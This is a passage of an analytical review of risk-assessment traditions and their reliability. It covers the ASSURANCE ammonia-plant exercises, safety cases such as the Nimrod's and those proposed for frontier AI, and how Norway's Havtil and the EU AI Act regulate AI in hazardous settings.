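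Choosing between general and specific measures also requires a judgement about risk, which risk analysis may be unable to supply. Suppose the platform company can afford either a clearer warning screen or an extra operator on each shift. The screen would prevent a fifth of the fires in the event tree. The operator would prevent a tenth of all fires, including those from causes that nobody has listed. The operator is the better choice only if unlisted causes produce more fires than the listed ones, which means more than 0.0029 a year. The event tree gives no estimate of fires from unlisted causes. Aven is right that the company cannot avoid judging how common they are, and the critics are right that a more detailed tree would not settle the question.

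A second reply is that analysis can make people overconfident. *Fukushima, risk, and probability* (Perrow, 2011) describes how engineers expected a tsunami of at most 10.5 feet and put the plant on a 13-foot cliff. They apparently did not consider the question further, and the wave that eventually came was between 30 and 46 feet high. Perrow recommends what the sociologist Lee Clarke calls "possibilistic" thinking, which also considers the worst that could happen, however unlikely.

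Fukushima supports this reply only in part. A member of Japan's parliament raised the tsunami danger with the plant's owner at least 20 times in 2003, and a former director of the plant said the thought of a tsunami had never crossed his mind. Better risk analysis might have helped, and Perrow agrees that a proper analysis would consider infrequent events. Worst-case thinking also needs a limit, because people can imagine a disaster for almost any technology. It makes most sense where the possible harm is enormous and the record is short, as with nuclear power.

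The third reply is that Aven's definition is too broad to explain much. If Perrow's modules, the carriers' backup crews and Hollnagel's studies of everyday work all count as risk management, the label does not help anyone choose among them. Perrow's theory at least predicts where to expect accidents, and high-reliability research identifies practices that might prevent them. Both make claims that evidence could show to be wrong, whereas defining risk as consequences and uncertainty predicts nothing about where accidents will happen or which practices prevent them.

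This objection is sound if Aven's definition is supposed to replace the other theories, but weaker if the definition only helps people use them. Doctors need a definition of disease to decide whether a treatment has worked, even though the definition does not explain infection. On the platform, analysts could conclude from Perrow's theory that one AI for all the pipes is dangerous, then use a risk assessment to judge how much separate systems would help and how good the evidence is.

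### What the debates leave out

Haavik thinks these debates have stalled and that they hide more important disagreements, including one about complexity. For Perrow, complexity lies in the interactions between parts, and an analyst can place systems on a scale of it. Hollnagel is more concerned with systems that are "intractable", meaning that people only partly understand how they work and that they may change before anyone has finished describing them. An AI system that its supplier updates every few days is intractable in this sense, and dividing it into modules would not keep the description up to date.

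Researchers have also neglected the question of how to observe work that goes well. Hollnagel proposes counting successes, but Haavik points out that researchers would first need better methods for describing what people do. Much of the work that keeps a system running, such as an operator's phone call, is informal and unrecorded. Haavik recommends learning from sociologists of work, who have studied such tasks for decades.

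Haavik also wants safety research to become more political. What counts as a source of risk affects who has to change. Blaming traffic deaths on drunk drivers, for example, draws attention away from unsafe cars and from planning rules that allow bars in places people can reach only by car. Similarly, calling the platform's 10% an operator failure rate makes the operators seem to be the problem, even if the supplier designed an AI that gives 40 false alarms a year.

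One of Haavik's examples comes from the oil industry, which has reorganised how it divides work between platforms and offices on land. A study of this change concluded that the industry could keep its list of defined accident situations, because the types of accident would be similar. Haavik would have expected a new negotiation over what to treat as a risk. Both views are reasonable, because gas fires, for example, can still happen, but the ways in which they start may have changed. Even if the list of accidents stays the same, the causes need a separate review.

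The table compares the main traditions, including those from earlier sections.

| Tradition | Uncertainty | People | Boundary | Main advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability-based risk | Probabilities of listed events | A source of errors with estimated rates | The plant and its listed accidents | Reduce the largest contributions to the calculated risk |
| Uncertainty-based risk | Probabilities, the strength of knowledge and possible surprises | A source of both errors and knowledge | Chosen by the analyst, with written assumptions | Combine risk assessment, caution and discussion |
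| Normal accident theory | Some interactions are impossible to foresee | Operators who may be unable to understand events in time | The whole system and the economic power behind it | Divide the system into modules or abandon it |
| High-reliability research | An alert organisation can catch the unexpected | Skilled staff who back each other up | The organisation that runs the technology | Build in redundancy and let people on the spot decide |
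| Safety-II | Conditions always vary | A source of flexibility | Everyday work | Study and support what makes work succeed |
| System-theoretic safety | Accident likelihoods are too unreliable to use | Controllers who need accurate feedback | Everyone who controls the hazard, up to the regulator | Design the system to control hazards |

### An AI that sorts X-rays

*Managing risk and resilience in autonomous and intelligent systems* (Macrae, 2024) reports 40 interviews with 35 people who worked on AI in English healthcare, about half of them in regulation or national policy. The interviews took place between 2019 and 2021, when the most advanced uses involved reading medical images. Macrae extended the SOTEC framework from the Uber analysis to cover 25 sources of risk and paired each with a source of resilience. For example, the risk of relying entirely on an AI is paired with keeping other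 safeguards, including low-technology ones. The interviews show what experienced people worried about and hoped for, but not which of the 25 remedies work.

One worrying use was "hard" triage, in which an AI removes apparently normal X-rays from the radiologists' list and no clinician looks at them. This contradicts one developer's view that the risks of medical AI were minimal because nobody would use it without supervision. A regulator explained that an AI may recognise 100 kinds of abnormality without being able to recognise "normal", so an image with some other abnormality could pass as healthy. Sending only low-confidence cases to a human would not solve this, because neural networks can be wrong with high confidence.

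Suppose a hospital takes 100,000 X-rays a year, the AI removes 40,000 of them, and one in 1,000 of those shows a serious problem. The AI then misses 40 patients a year.

The hospital might follow Perrow and refuse to use hard triage for urgent conditions. One clinician similarly suggested using AI only where doctors have several opportunities to find a problem. If doctors caught half of the remaining patients at each later appointment, three appointments would reduce the 40 to five, but a patient with a fast-moving disease might not have time for three appointments.

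High-reliability researchers would favour a second reader who could overrule the AI. If a radiologist eventually read every image, they might find most of the 40, but the hospital would save much less staff time. A second AI would be cheaper, but it might miss the same patients if the developers had trained it on similar images.

Some clinicians suggested continually auditing 10% of images. For the removed X-rays, the hospital would check 4,000 a year and find about four of the 40 missed patients, so the audit would mainly be useful for detecting whether the AI gets worse. Suppose the hospital investigates whenever a year's audit finds eight or more misses, which would happen by chance in about 5% of years if the miss rate stayed the same. If the miss rate doubled, the audit would trigger an investigation in only about 55% of years. An audit rule that sounds cautious can be inadequate when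 errors are rare, and the hospital needs an estimate of the miss rate to know whether its rule is adequate.

Under Safety-II, the hospital would study how staff already catch problems. For instance, radiographers might mention a worrying image to a radiologist in the corridor. Hard triage could unintentionally end that habit, because the radiologist would no longer expect to see the image. Leveson would be more interested in the 40 missed patients than in the 39,960 correct removals, and would ask who sets the AI's threshold and whether they learn about the misses. The hospital can do both, but observing everyday work is more urgent before it introduces the AI, while the informal checks still exist.

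The people Macrae interviewed also worried that the AI might suddenly become unavailable, for example if its supplier closed down. Hospitals redesign their services around a particular AI and cannot easily replace it. In two weeks without the AI, people at this hospital would have to read about 1,500 extra X-rays. The hospital can plan for that backlog without knowing whether the cause will be a bankruptcy, a faulty update or something nobody has thought of. But to decide how many radiologists to keep available, it still needs a rough idea of how often the AI might fail and for how long.

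## How can anyone tell whether a risk assessment is right?

A risk estimate, such as the gas platform's 0.0029 fires a year, is reliable if different teams would reach about the same answer, and valid if it is close to the real risk. If two teams both calculated 0.0029 but forgot that operators sometimes reopen the valves too early, their estimate would be reliable but not valid. Reliability is much easier to check, because the teams' answers can be compared without waiting to see how often fires happen. If two estimates differ by a factor of 100, at least one of them is badly wrong.

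### Several teams, one chemical plant

Between 1988 and 1990, the European Commission's Joint Research Centre had 11 teams analyse the same ammonia plant. Markert, Nivolianitou and Christou (2000) recall in *ASSURANCE* that the results differed greatly and that the organisers could not trace the differences to their sources in enough detail. Maggi, Verna and Stevens report in *Case Studies Illustrate the Benefits of Simulation Modeling* that the results differed by a factor of more than 100,000.

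A second exercise, called ASSURANCE, ran from 1998 to 2001. Seven teams analysed an ammonia store that supplied a fertiliser factory, and *Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments* (Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues, 2002) compares their results. Six of the teams estimated how often each of 11 accidents would happen. The organisers then gave them some shared assumptions and had them recalculate. The table shows the ratio of the highest estimate to the lowest for four of the accidents.

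| Accident | First round | With shared assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| A 10-inch pipe breaks | 20,000 | 6 |
| The arm that unloads ships breaks or comes loose | 1,400 | 600 |
| The arm that unloads trucks breaks or comes loose | 25,000 | 14,000 |
| A truck's tank bursts | 150 | 3,100 |

The teams' estimates for the pipe had differed mainly because their assumptions differed. Some had assumed 10 metres of pipe and others 900, and one had assumed that it was in use for only 20 hours a year. Sharing assumptions reduced the spread much less for the unloading arms and increased it for the truck's tank. Lauridsen and colleagues describe the remaining spread as mostly one to two orders of magnitude, but for four of the 11 accidents the estimates still differed by a factor of more than 200.

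Most of the disagreement about the truck arm came from one team, whose estimate was 350 times the next highest. This team included trucks that move off by accident and two kinds of faulty connection. No general data existed for these causes, so the team had to guess. Without its estimate, the spread would fall to a factor of 40. But this team may have been the only one to take those causes seriously, in which case discarding its estimate would improve reliability but harm validity.

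The teams agreed more closely on rankings. In the second round, all six ranked the ship arm accident as the most frequent, and four of the six ranked the burst truck tank as the least frequent. This agreement is encouraging for a company deciding what to fix first, but it does not help a regulator who has to compare a figure with a limit.

The seventh team counted how many independent things would have to go wrong for each accident to happen, instead of estimating frequencies. It ranked the burst truck tank among the most likely accidents and the ship arm among the least likely, nearly the reverse of the other teams' rankings. Lauridsen and colleagues blame the method, which counts barriers but doesn't account for how good each one is.

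The differences would have mattered to people living nearby. Five teams produced comparable maps of the area in which a permanent resident would face at least a one in 100,000 chance per year of dying in an accident at the plant. The average radius of this area ranged from 125 to 1,310 metres, so the largest area was about 110 times the smallest. (Later summaries, including Maggi and colleagues', mention only a threefold difference in radius.) At a risk of one in a million per year, the Dutch limit for new plants, the radius varied less, from 820 to 1,676 metres.

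Some of the spread arose because teams interpreted the same terms differently. For a "catastrophic rupture" of the refrigerated tank, some teams assumed that the tank vanished and released everything at once, while others assumed that the outer concrete wall would hold the liquid. Gaps in the science also contributed. Estimates of how much ammonia would evaporate after a spill on water ranged from 8% to 60%. In *ASSURANCE*, a report on the French team's part in the exercise, Hourtolou (2002) identifies expert judgement as the largest source of variation overall.

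One remedy is to make everyone use the same method. *Benchmark risk analysis models*, a Dutch comparison of five sets of tools on an invented plant, found results within roughly a factor of ten of each other, and concluded that further improvement would be difficult unless the law required the standard handbooks. The Netherlands later prescribed a single model. Pasman and Fabiano, in *Trends, problems and outlook in risk assessments*, call this scientifically unsatisfactory, because it reduces the analyst's influence on the result without making the result more realistic. A single model still has some value in planning, where two identical factories should get identical safety zones, although any error in the model will affect all the zones in the same way.

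### Counting the accidents

Waiting to see whether one platform has a fire does little to show whether its estimated fire rate is right. If the true rate is 0.0029 fires a year, the chance of 30 years without a fire is 92%, and if the true rate is ten times higher, the chance is still 42%.

Pooling records from many plants makes it easier to check their risk analyses. In *Can Process Plant QRA Reduce Risk?*, Taylor (2016) followed up 92 quantitative risk analyses of process plants over 36 years. The plants had 26 major accidents in 7,134 unit-years, where a unit-year is one section of a plant operating for one year. Sixteen of the accidents were fatal, killing 138 people. Taylor gives the accident rate as 5.3 per 1,000 unit-years, about ten times what the analyses had predicted, but 26 accidents in 7,134 unit-years is 3.6 per 1,000, about seven times the prediction. Either way, the analyses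 implied about four accidents, and 26 is far too many to attribute to chance.

Taylor then leaves out the accidents that happened because nobody had carried out the recommended safety measures, and the rate falls to 0.7 per 1,000 unit-years, within a factor of 2 of the prediction. This comparison is fair only if the predictions assumed that companies would follow the recommendations. The lower rate also understates the risk to people near the plants, who were exposed to all 26 accidents.

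The close match is also weaker evidence than it seems. A rate of 0.7 per 1,000 corresponds to about five accidents, and with so few, the true rate could be anywhere from less than half the prediction to about three times it. Taylor also reports that the analyses had failed to predict five of the accidents. If these are the same five, the match is a coincidence, because the predicted rate covered only accidents on the analysts' lists, and these five were not on them.

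A good risk assessment can also help prevent the harm it predicts, which makes it harder to test. One of Taylor's analyses recommended a shelter near a place where employees queued for transport. Five years later, a cloud of chlorine drifted across the queue, but everyone was in the shelter and nobody was hurt. Someone who only counted injuries would conclude that the analysts had exaggerated the danger.

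### Accidents that follow from reasonable beliefs

Some of the accidents Taylor's analyses missed were hard to blame on anyone. One was a runaway chemical reaction that remains unexplained and that nobody has managed to reproduce in a laboratory. In another, hydrogen exploded in a diesel tank. The analysts had not known this could happen, although someone had published an earlier case.

The sociologist John Downer introduced the term "epistemic accident" for an accident that happens because engineers held a belief that was reasonable at the time but false. His main example, in *737-Cabriolet* (2011), is an Aloha Airlines Boeing 737 that lost a large section of its roof in flight in 1988, killing a flight attendant. The designers had expected any tear in the fuselage to stop at reinforcing straps, and tests had supported this expectation. But many tiny cracks had formed along a row of rivets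 and joined up.

A simple, loosely coupled system should avoid Perrow's normal accidents. Simplicity gives less protection against epistemic accidents, because even a single part can behave differently from how its designers expect. Downer expects more epistemic accidents in innovative technologies, where engineers have less experience to correct their beliefs. Engineers can also learn more from epistemic accidents than from normal ones, because a false belief about metal fatigue applies to every similar aircraft, while an unlucky combination of failures may never recur.

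AI components that learn from data probably make epistemic accidents more likely. An engineer who designs a valve can explain why it should close, but the developers of the gas-warning AI know mainly that it did well in tests, and have to assume that the tests resemble conditions on the platform. If every leak in their records happened while a compressor was running, the AI might have learned to rely partly on the compressor's sound, and it would still pass any test based on those records. The developers could reasonably trust it until gas leaked while the compressor was off. Aircraft designs also change slowly enough for engineers to learn from decades of service, while a supplier may replace an AI model before anyone has learned much about it.

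However, a developer can test an AI on a million simulated leaks, far more tests than anyone could run on real fuselages. This could reveal many false beliefs cheaply, as long as the people who built the simulator did not share them.

Whether a mistake was "reasonable" has to be judged carefully, because any company would rather have had an epistemic accident than a negligent one. Investigators of the Aloha accident also blamed the airline's maintenance programme, which should have found the damage. Uber's failure to provide for pedestrians away from crosswalks was not a reasonable mistake, since the company was training its own drivers to watch for them.

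### Studying work instead of accidents

If accidents are too rare to test an assessment, researchers can study something more common. Rae, Provan and Aboelssaad argue in *A manifesto for Reality-based Safety Science* (2020) that safety research has stagnated because hardly anyone tests whether its methods work. In their view, theorists propose big ideas, other researchers apply them without question, and practitioners follow standards and rarely record what they learn in a usable form.

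By this standard, a line of research makes progress only if it produces new predictions and some of them come true. Rae and colleagues say that STAMP is almost exactly the same theory as in 2004, despite many published applications. They also say that nobody has found a case where STAMP and a rival called FRAM make different testable predictions. They make the same criticism of risk assessment, normal accident theory, high-reliability research and Safety-II, so it applies to every side in the debates about accidents.

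To remedy this, they propose seven commitments for researchers. Researchers should study work rather than accidents, because accidents are rare and researchers learn about them only through an investigator's interpretation. They should also watch the work directly, describe it before recommending changes, prefer real cases to worked examples, and treat practitioners as partners. "Work" includes what safety staff do, such as writing a risk assessment and persuading a manager to read it.

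Taylor's study shows why that last kind of work matters. Managers rarely rejected a recommendation outright, but they asked for further study or postponed the change until the next major shutdown, by which time everyone had forgotten it. One warning about a pipeline would have had to pass through eight layers of management in three companies. Better failure data would not have solved this problem. After two large accidents in 1994, Taylor's group began to add photographs and histories of similar accidents, along with a cost-benefit analysis of each recommendation. Managers accepted every recommendation after that, though some took years to carry out. There was no comparison group, so other changes may have contributed.

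Analysts can observe the gas platform to check the inputs to their fire rate, such as whether operators really act on nine warnings out of ten, but they cannot get the rate itself this way. They may also find things they never thought to include.

### What could count against an assessment?

Aven's *Quantitative Risk Assessment* (2011) examines three cases, including the siting of a liquefied natural gas plant, and concludes that risk assessments do not in general meet the requirements of reliability and validity. Aven and Heide (2009) write in *Reliability and validity of risk analysis* that the meaning of these requirements depends on the approach to risk assessment. An estimate of a frequency is valid if it is close to the true frequency, but this test can't be applied to probabilities that express degrees of belief, as Aven's do, because they have no true value.

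An assessment based on degrees of belief describes what the analysts know, so readers should judge it by whether the reasoning is sound and whether the analysts have stated their assumptions and admitted what they do not know. Two teams with different knowledge may justifiably reach different figures. By this standard, it would be acceptable that teams in the ammonia exercise used different failure data, but not that some never said how much pipe they had assumed.

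There may be no way to show that such an assessment is wrong. If the platform has a fire in its first year, the analyst can reply that events with a probability of 0.29% do happen. If a hidden assumption turns out to be false, the analyst can say that the probability was correct given the knowledge at the time. Judging the quality of the reasoning is also hard. Rob Alexander and others at the University of York point out that defenders of quantitative risk assessment rely on separating good assessments from bad ones, which is very difficult.

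An error range that is too narrow could still count against an assessment. Lauridsen and colleagues mention an earlier European exercise in which each team's error range was much narrower than the spread of the teams' estimates. These teams were overconfident under any interpretation of probability. Analysts could also test the grades for strength of knowledge. If they later have to revise "strong" assessments as often and as much as "weak" ones, the grades are not worth reporting.

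The best test of a risk assessment is to check its estimates for common events. Suppose 100 platforms use the same AI for five years and have 100 leaks. The event tree predicts one or two fires if the AI misses 5% of leaks and about three if it misses 20%, so counting fires would hardly help to show which rate is right. Counting missed leaks would help more, because there would be about five at the lower rate and 20 at the higher one. The companies could agree in advance to withdraw the 5% estimate if the AI missed ten or more leaks. They would then withdraw a correct estimate only about 3% of the time. They would almost certainly withdraw the estimate if the true rate were 20%, but only about half the time if it were 10%. This test would not validate the whole event tree, which may still lack a branch, but the analysts would have stated beforehand what result would count against their estimate.

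### Safety cases

A safety case sets out the reasoning so that others can attack it. Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, and British offshore installations have had to produce them since the inquiry into Piper Alpha. Pasman and Rogers, in *Can we verify and intrinsically validate risk assessment results?*, describe a common way to draw one, called Goal Structuring Notation, in which separate symbols show the claims, the evidence, the assumptions and the strategy that links them. Part of a safety case for the gas platform might read as follows:

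- **Claim:** The AI will miss no more than 7% of leaks on this platform.
- **Evidence:** It missed 50 of 1,000 real leaks on similar platforms.
- **Argument:** Leaks on this platform will resemble those 1,000.
- **Assumption:** The supplier has not changed the AI since.

A critic can accept the evidence and still reject the claim, for instance because the other platforms are in calmer waters, but cannot challenge the 5% figure in an event tree in this way.

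Judging how much confidence a whole safety case deserves is harder. Pasman and Rogers report that Graydon and Holloway studied 12 methods for scoring this confidence and, for each method, found an example in which it gave an implausible result. The scores can therefore hide the weak points that the safety case was supposed to expose.

Safety cases can also fail because the people who write them already believe the conclusion. In September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had probably reached a hot pipe, a danger that the aircraft's recent safety case should have identified but did not. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official inquiry, reported in 2009 that the people involved had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for some 30 years. They treated the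 safety case as paperwork and left many of the listed hazards unresolved. The document was supposed to contain everything a critic needed, but nobody with enough independence and curiosity read it closely.

One disaster does not show that safety cases do more harm than good, but Rae and colleagues found little or no research on whether safety cases make systems safer. Regulators in aviation, rail, shipping, oil and nuclear power still rely on them or on an equivalent.

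### Safety cases for frontier AI

AI developers have now borrowed the idea of safety cases. Anthropic and Google DeepMind include them in their safety policies, and the UK AI Security Institute has published outlines for them. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) object in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that this work uses the term "safety case" but omits much of the method.

Feakins and colleagues mainly object to the timing of AI safety cases. In other industries, engineers start a safety case when development begins and update it until they retire the system. AI safety cases mostly concern the decision to release a finished model, and their claim that it is safe is based on tests that found nothing seriously wrong. Feakins and colleagues compare this with aircraft engines, which are safe because of decisions engineers made throughout the design, not just because test planes did not crash. An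 AI safety case should similarly cover choices made before and during training, such as whether to change the training to make a model less able to help with chemical or biological weapons.

Feakins and colleagues also find mistakes in the arguments themselves. One outline goes straight from evidence to the claim that a system poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack, without an argument to connect them. In the gas platform example, this would mean deleting the third line of the safety case, which is the line most worth challenging. Another paper implies that arguments about an organisation's culture matter only for less capable systems. Feakins and colleagues suggest the opposite, because a more capable system could do more damage in a careless organisation.

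Feakins and colleagues warn that AI safety cases could become "paper safety", documents that merely confirm a decision someone has already made. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had also worried that safety cases make people reason worse, and said that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that building a proper safety case involves collecting evidence about risk throughout development.

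This reply is only partly convincing. The Nimrod's safety case came from an industry with long experience of the method, and it still became paper safety. Feakins and colleagues are right that AI developers cannot appeal to the success of safety cases elsewhere if they don't use the same techniques, but that success is itself largely untested. The comparison with engines is also limited, because engineers understand how the shape of a turbine blade affects its strength much better than anyone understands how training data affects what a model does. AI developers therefore have to rely more on tests, even if they document every decision carefully.

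An influential paper on AI safety cases suggested that reviewers also consider a "risk case", which argues that the system is dangerous. Feakins and colleagues object that Britain's Ministry of Defence has considered and rejected the risk case, and that its inventors meant it to replace the safety case, not accompany it. The proposal deserves more sympathy, because neither objection shows that using both would fail. For example, a second team with the time, access and authority to argue that the Nimrod was unsafe might have asked what would happen if fuel reached a hot pipe.

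## How do regulators apply ideas of risk to AI?

Many regulators call their rules "risk-based", but they mean different things by it. Norway's petroleum rules require each company to work out what could go wrong on its own installation and how much it knows about that. The European Union's AI Act sorts uses of AI into categories in advance, and what the supplier and the user must do depends on the category.

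### Norway's new definition

Norway's petroleum regulator, now called Havtil (the Norwegian Ocean Industry Authority), used to define risk as the combination of probabilities and consequences. On 1 January 2015 it changed the definition to the consequences of the activities, with associated uncertainty. This differs from Aven's definition only in notation. The Norwegian Government's white paper *Risk, development and follow-up* also describes likelihood times consequence as insufficient for managing risk.

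Havtil said it made the change to stop companies from making important decisions on too weak a basis. It put the new wording in the guidelines to the regulations. Havtil called the wording a clarification that imposed no new requirements and agreed with international standards such as ISO 31000. Legal duties stayed the same, so any effect had to come from people thinking about risk differently.

### What changed in practice

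*Risk in transit*, discussed earlier, found through interviews that awareness of uncertainty had increased, but that audits were harder to structure because companies understood uncertainty differently. In *An uncertain risk concept?*, Standal, Holen and colleagues (2023) found wide disagreement among 12 risk professionals, ten with at least 20 years' experience, from four Norwegian oil and gas companies. Some thought that probability and consequence already covered uncertainty, for example through confidence intervals, and one called the matter an "academic issue that doesn't concern me". Others added uncertainty as a third rating in the risk matrix. A majority saw it as something broader, and several of them stressed the assumptions behind an analysis.

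On the gas platform, an analyst from the first group might report that the AI misses between 4% and 7% of leaks. An analyst from the second might report 5% and rate the uncertainty as moderate. An analyst from the third might ask whether the supplier has changed the AI since the tests. All three could say they had followed the new definition, and an auditor would have to compare three very different documents.

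Few of the interviewees thought their methods had changed much. The bigger change was that they could now point to the regulator's definition when they described their doubts to managers, and so avoid seeming vague or indecisive. Standal and colleagues did not find out what managers did with this information. *Redefinition of Risk in Norwegian Petroleum* (2023), a study of seven operational decision-makers, reports greater awareness, some new tools and a need for better methods. These decision-makers named new technology as one source of uncertainty.

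This evidence is modest because the studies are small and rely on people's own accounts of a change that happened years earlier. In Standal and colleagues' study, a contact person at each company passed on the invitations, so people interested in the subject may have been more likely to accept. One risk manager in that study said that analysts had become more open about their assumptions, but was not sure whether the definition was the reason. None of the studies measured whether leaks or accidents became rarer.

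### A standard catches up

The regulations refer companies to an industry standard, NORSOK Z-013, as one way to meet the requirements for risk assessment. The standard kept its old probability-based definition of risk until 2024, nine years after the regulator had replaced its own. *Does the 2024 version of the NORSOK Z-013 standard bridge the gap* (Lorentzen-Styr, Bjørnsen and Røyksund, 2025) compares the new version with the one from 2010. The new version includes strength of knowledge and a method for finding critical assumptions, similar to the assumption-deviation table for the gas platform. It no longer uses the risk matrix to present results, and it puts less emphasis on acceptance criteria.

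It also lets companies skip some of the calculation when a design is familiar. A company can argue that the explosion risk on a new platform is no higher than on similar platforms already in operation, provided the new one meets a set of conditions called a "validity envelope". For explosions, these include natural ventilation, natural gas as the only fuel and a maximum size. The conditions are all physical, so a platform could meet them even if a new AI had changed how its operators respond to leaks. An initial review is supposed to identify special features that rule out the simplified method, but the analysts would have to recognise the AI as a special feature.

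Lorentzen-Styr and colleagues also found gaps between the standard and risk science. The standard does not explain what a probability means or what counts as a major accident hazard, and it does not mention resilience. They think research lags behind the standard on the simplified comparisons with familiar designs, because researchers have offered little guidance on how to make them. Lorentzen-Styr and colleagues work at the University of Stavanger, as Aven does, so they unsurprisingly judge the standard by the ideas of risk science. The unclear meaning of probability could still cause practical trouble, because one company might use "1%" to mean a long-run frequency and another might use it to mean a degree of belief. The team has not studied whether the new standard has changed what companies do.

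### Existing rules, applied to AI

Havtil has not written separate regulations for AI. *Follow-up of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2025), its letter to the industry, explains how each of the existing rules applies to AI.

Under one rule, a company that knows too little about how a solution will affect safety must choose solutions that reduce this uncertainty. Of the two AIs with the same observed miss rate, this rule favours the one tested on 1,000 real leaks over the one tested on 20 simulated ones.

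Another rule requires companies to qualify new technology before they use it. They must set criteria for development, testing and use that represent the real conditions. Havtil adds that the tests must cover failures and accidents as well as normal operation, and should examine how people, the AI and the organisation perform together. For the gas-warning AI, the company would therefore need both a good score on recorded leaks and a test like the staged leaks described earlier, with the AI silenced.

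Fire and gas detection systems must also be able to work independently of other systems, even if a company adds AI to them. For example, a company could not let its gas detection depend on the same AI that controls production.

Havtil concludes that the precautionary principle must apply to AI because knowledge about it is weak, though by Aven's definitions the cautionary principle would often be enough. However, caution can lead to more accidents. Suppose that the old gas alarm is known to miss 10% of leaks, while the new AI probably misses 5% but might miss 25%. Keeping the old alarm means 0.0038 fires a year per platform instead of an expected 0.0029. Across 100 platforms, that is about one extra fire every 11 years.

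The rules do not force companies to accept this loss. They also require companies to choose the solution with the best overall results, unless it costs far too much for the risk it removes. A company could run both alarms while it collects data on the AI, which would reduce the uncertainty without giving up the AI's likely benefit.

### How much credit a human gets

Havtil commissioned a report on AI from DNV, the Norwegian company that publishes the guidance companies use to qualify new technology. The report, *"State of the art" for responsible use of artificial intelligence* (Markussen, van der Meulen and colleagues, 2024), concludes that this guidance is not enough for AI, because it mainly concerns physical components and a new AI may require changes elsewhere on the installation. For example, if operators can no longer tell when something is wrong, the company may need to replace a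 manual shutdown with an automatic one.

They expect detection to be the main difficulty in many cases. A barrier helps only if someone or something notices that it is needed, and an AI may not raise an alarm in a situation it was not trained for. Bad data can mislead the AI and the operator at the same time. The safest arrangement is a sensor that triggers a shutdown at a fixed limit, whatever the AI's output. This works for hazards that a few measurements can reveal, such as excessive pressure, but not for every hazard. Small deviations are hard for people to spot too.

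There is no agreed method for calculating the probability that software contains a serious flaw or that it will meet the inputs that expose one. The standards therefore limit what a company can claim. Analysts must assume that a control function not built to strict safety standards will have a dangerous undetected fault more than once every ten years. If a barrier depends on a person acting, the standards recommend assuming that it reduces the risk by at most a factor of ten.

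Suppose the company let an ordinary AI control the pipe pressure, and every dangerous fault would cause a fire unless an operator stepped in. If the AI had one dangerous fault every ten years and the operator cut the number of fires tenfold, there would be one fire every 100 years at best. To reach the hypothetical limit of one fire in 300 years, the company would need another independent barrier that stopped at least two thirds of the remaining fires.

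The platform's operators fail to act on 10% of warnings, which is the lowest failure rate this recommendation allows. A supplier who claimed that operators would catch 99% of the AI's mistakes would get no extra credit. The limits are crude, since a well-trained operator with plenty of time gets no more credit than one who barely meets them. But they stop a company from using a confident guess about people or software to make a risk look acceptable. This fits well with uncertainty-based risk, even though the limits are numbers.

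The standards for safety functions are so strict that Markussen and colleagues do not expect AI to be used in them soon. They expect it first in advice and planning, and later in control, where the requirements are much lighter. These uses can also contribute to accidents, for example if an AI that plans maintenance postpones a repair that should have gone ahead. In Havtil's *AI requires a holistic perspective*, Torleif Husebø, the regulator's head of process integrity, warns that it is only a small step from AI that optimises drilling to AI with a safety-critical impact.

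### What the auditors found

Lootz, Bergh and Heide (2025), who work at Havtil, describe what it has learned from audits and meetings since 2018. They met developers and managers from other industries who did not know that they had to qualify new technology before using it. They found no requirement for development teams to know about risk assessment, and no plans to familiarize them with offshore work.

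Projects involved users to some extent, but sometimes late. Some users also focused on normal operations, when how the system would perform in an accident was more important. Companies often left out the safety delegates, who represent the workers. Some suppliers changed or updated a product without telling the buyer.

Many experts and managers told Havtil that their systems would be safe because a human would always be in the loop. They seemed unaware of research showing that people monitor automated systems poorly over long periods. The risk assessments also tended to consider one person with one AI, although a control room contains several people and many systems. Assessors could therefore approve the gas-warning AI without considering that its operator was also answering alarms from three other systems.

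Some developers, however, knew a lot about major accidents and wanted to qualify their products properly. Developers disagreed about language models that use a company's own documents to answer questions. Some thought highly of them, while others strongly opposed using them in high-risk work because a small change in wording could distort safety-critical information.

These first-hand observations of the projects deserve to be taken seriously. But Lootz and colleagues give no counts, so readers cannot tell whether users joined late in a tenth of the projects or in most of them.

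They also argue that the 2015 definition is especially valuable for AI, because talking about uncertainty helped them discuss safety with newcomers to the industry. They are partly judging their own work, since Heide led the clarification. Most of their findings also don't depend on the new definition. An auditor could have objected to late user involvement or an unqualified product under the old definition, and Havtil said that the new one added no requirements.

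The definition of risk matters more when there are no data. Nobody has reported an AI incident to Havtil, and Lootz and colleagues have seen no systematic reporting inside companies. The industry has no criteria for what counts as an AI incident, so there would probably be few reports whether or not AI had contributed to any leaks. If an AI postponed a repair and the part later leaked, for example, the company might well record a maintenance failure. The lack of reports looks reassuring if risk depends on the record of past incidents, but under the new definition it is a reason for caution. In Havtil's *Weak risk management of AI in high-hazard industry*, Lootz also regards the missing data as a missed opportunity to learn.

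The Norwegian industry has good reason to value such records. The regulator has tracked warning signs such as gas leaks since 1999, and the indicators for major hazards have improved over the long term. Lootz and colleagues partly attribute this to systematic learning from incidents. The improvement began well before 2015, so it is not evidence for the new definition.

### The AI Act's categories

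The AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity (Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). This is almost word for word the definition in the 2010 version of the Norwegian standard NORSOK Z-013. The EU adopted the definition in 2024, the same year the standard dropped it.

The definition has little to do with how the Act sorts AI systems. The categories depend mainly on what a system is for, and nobody has to calculate a probability to assign one. The European Commission's *AI Act* page describes four levels of risk.

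| Level | Examples | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable risk | Social scoring, emotion recognition at work | Banned |
| High risk | Safety components in critical infrastructure, CV-sorting software, exam scoring | Detailed requirements |
| Limited risk | Chatbots, AI-generated images | Duty to inform people |
| Minimal or no risk | Spam filters | No new duties |

Under the EU AI Act, a system can be high-risk because it is a safety component of a regulated product, such as a machine, or because the Act lists its use as high-risk. Suppliers of high-risk systems must manage the risks, document the system and make human oversight possible, among other things. General-purpose models have separate rules based on their capabilities.

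Categories have advantages. A supplier of CV-sorting software cannot avoid the requirements by estimating the probability of harm at one in a million. Companies can usually find out which requirements apply to them without hiring a risk analyst, and the Act covers harms such as discrimination that rules about fires and blowouts were not meant to address.

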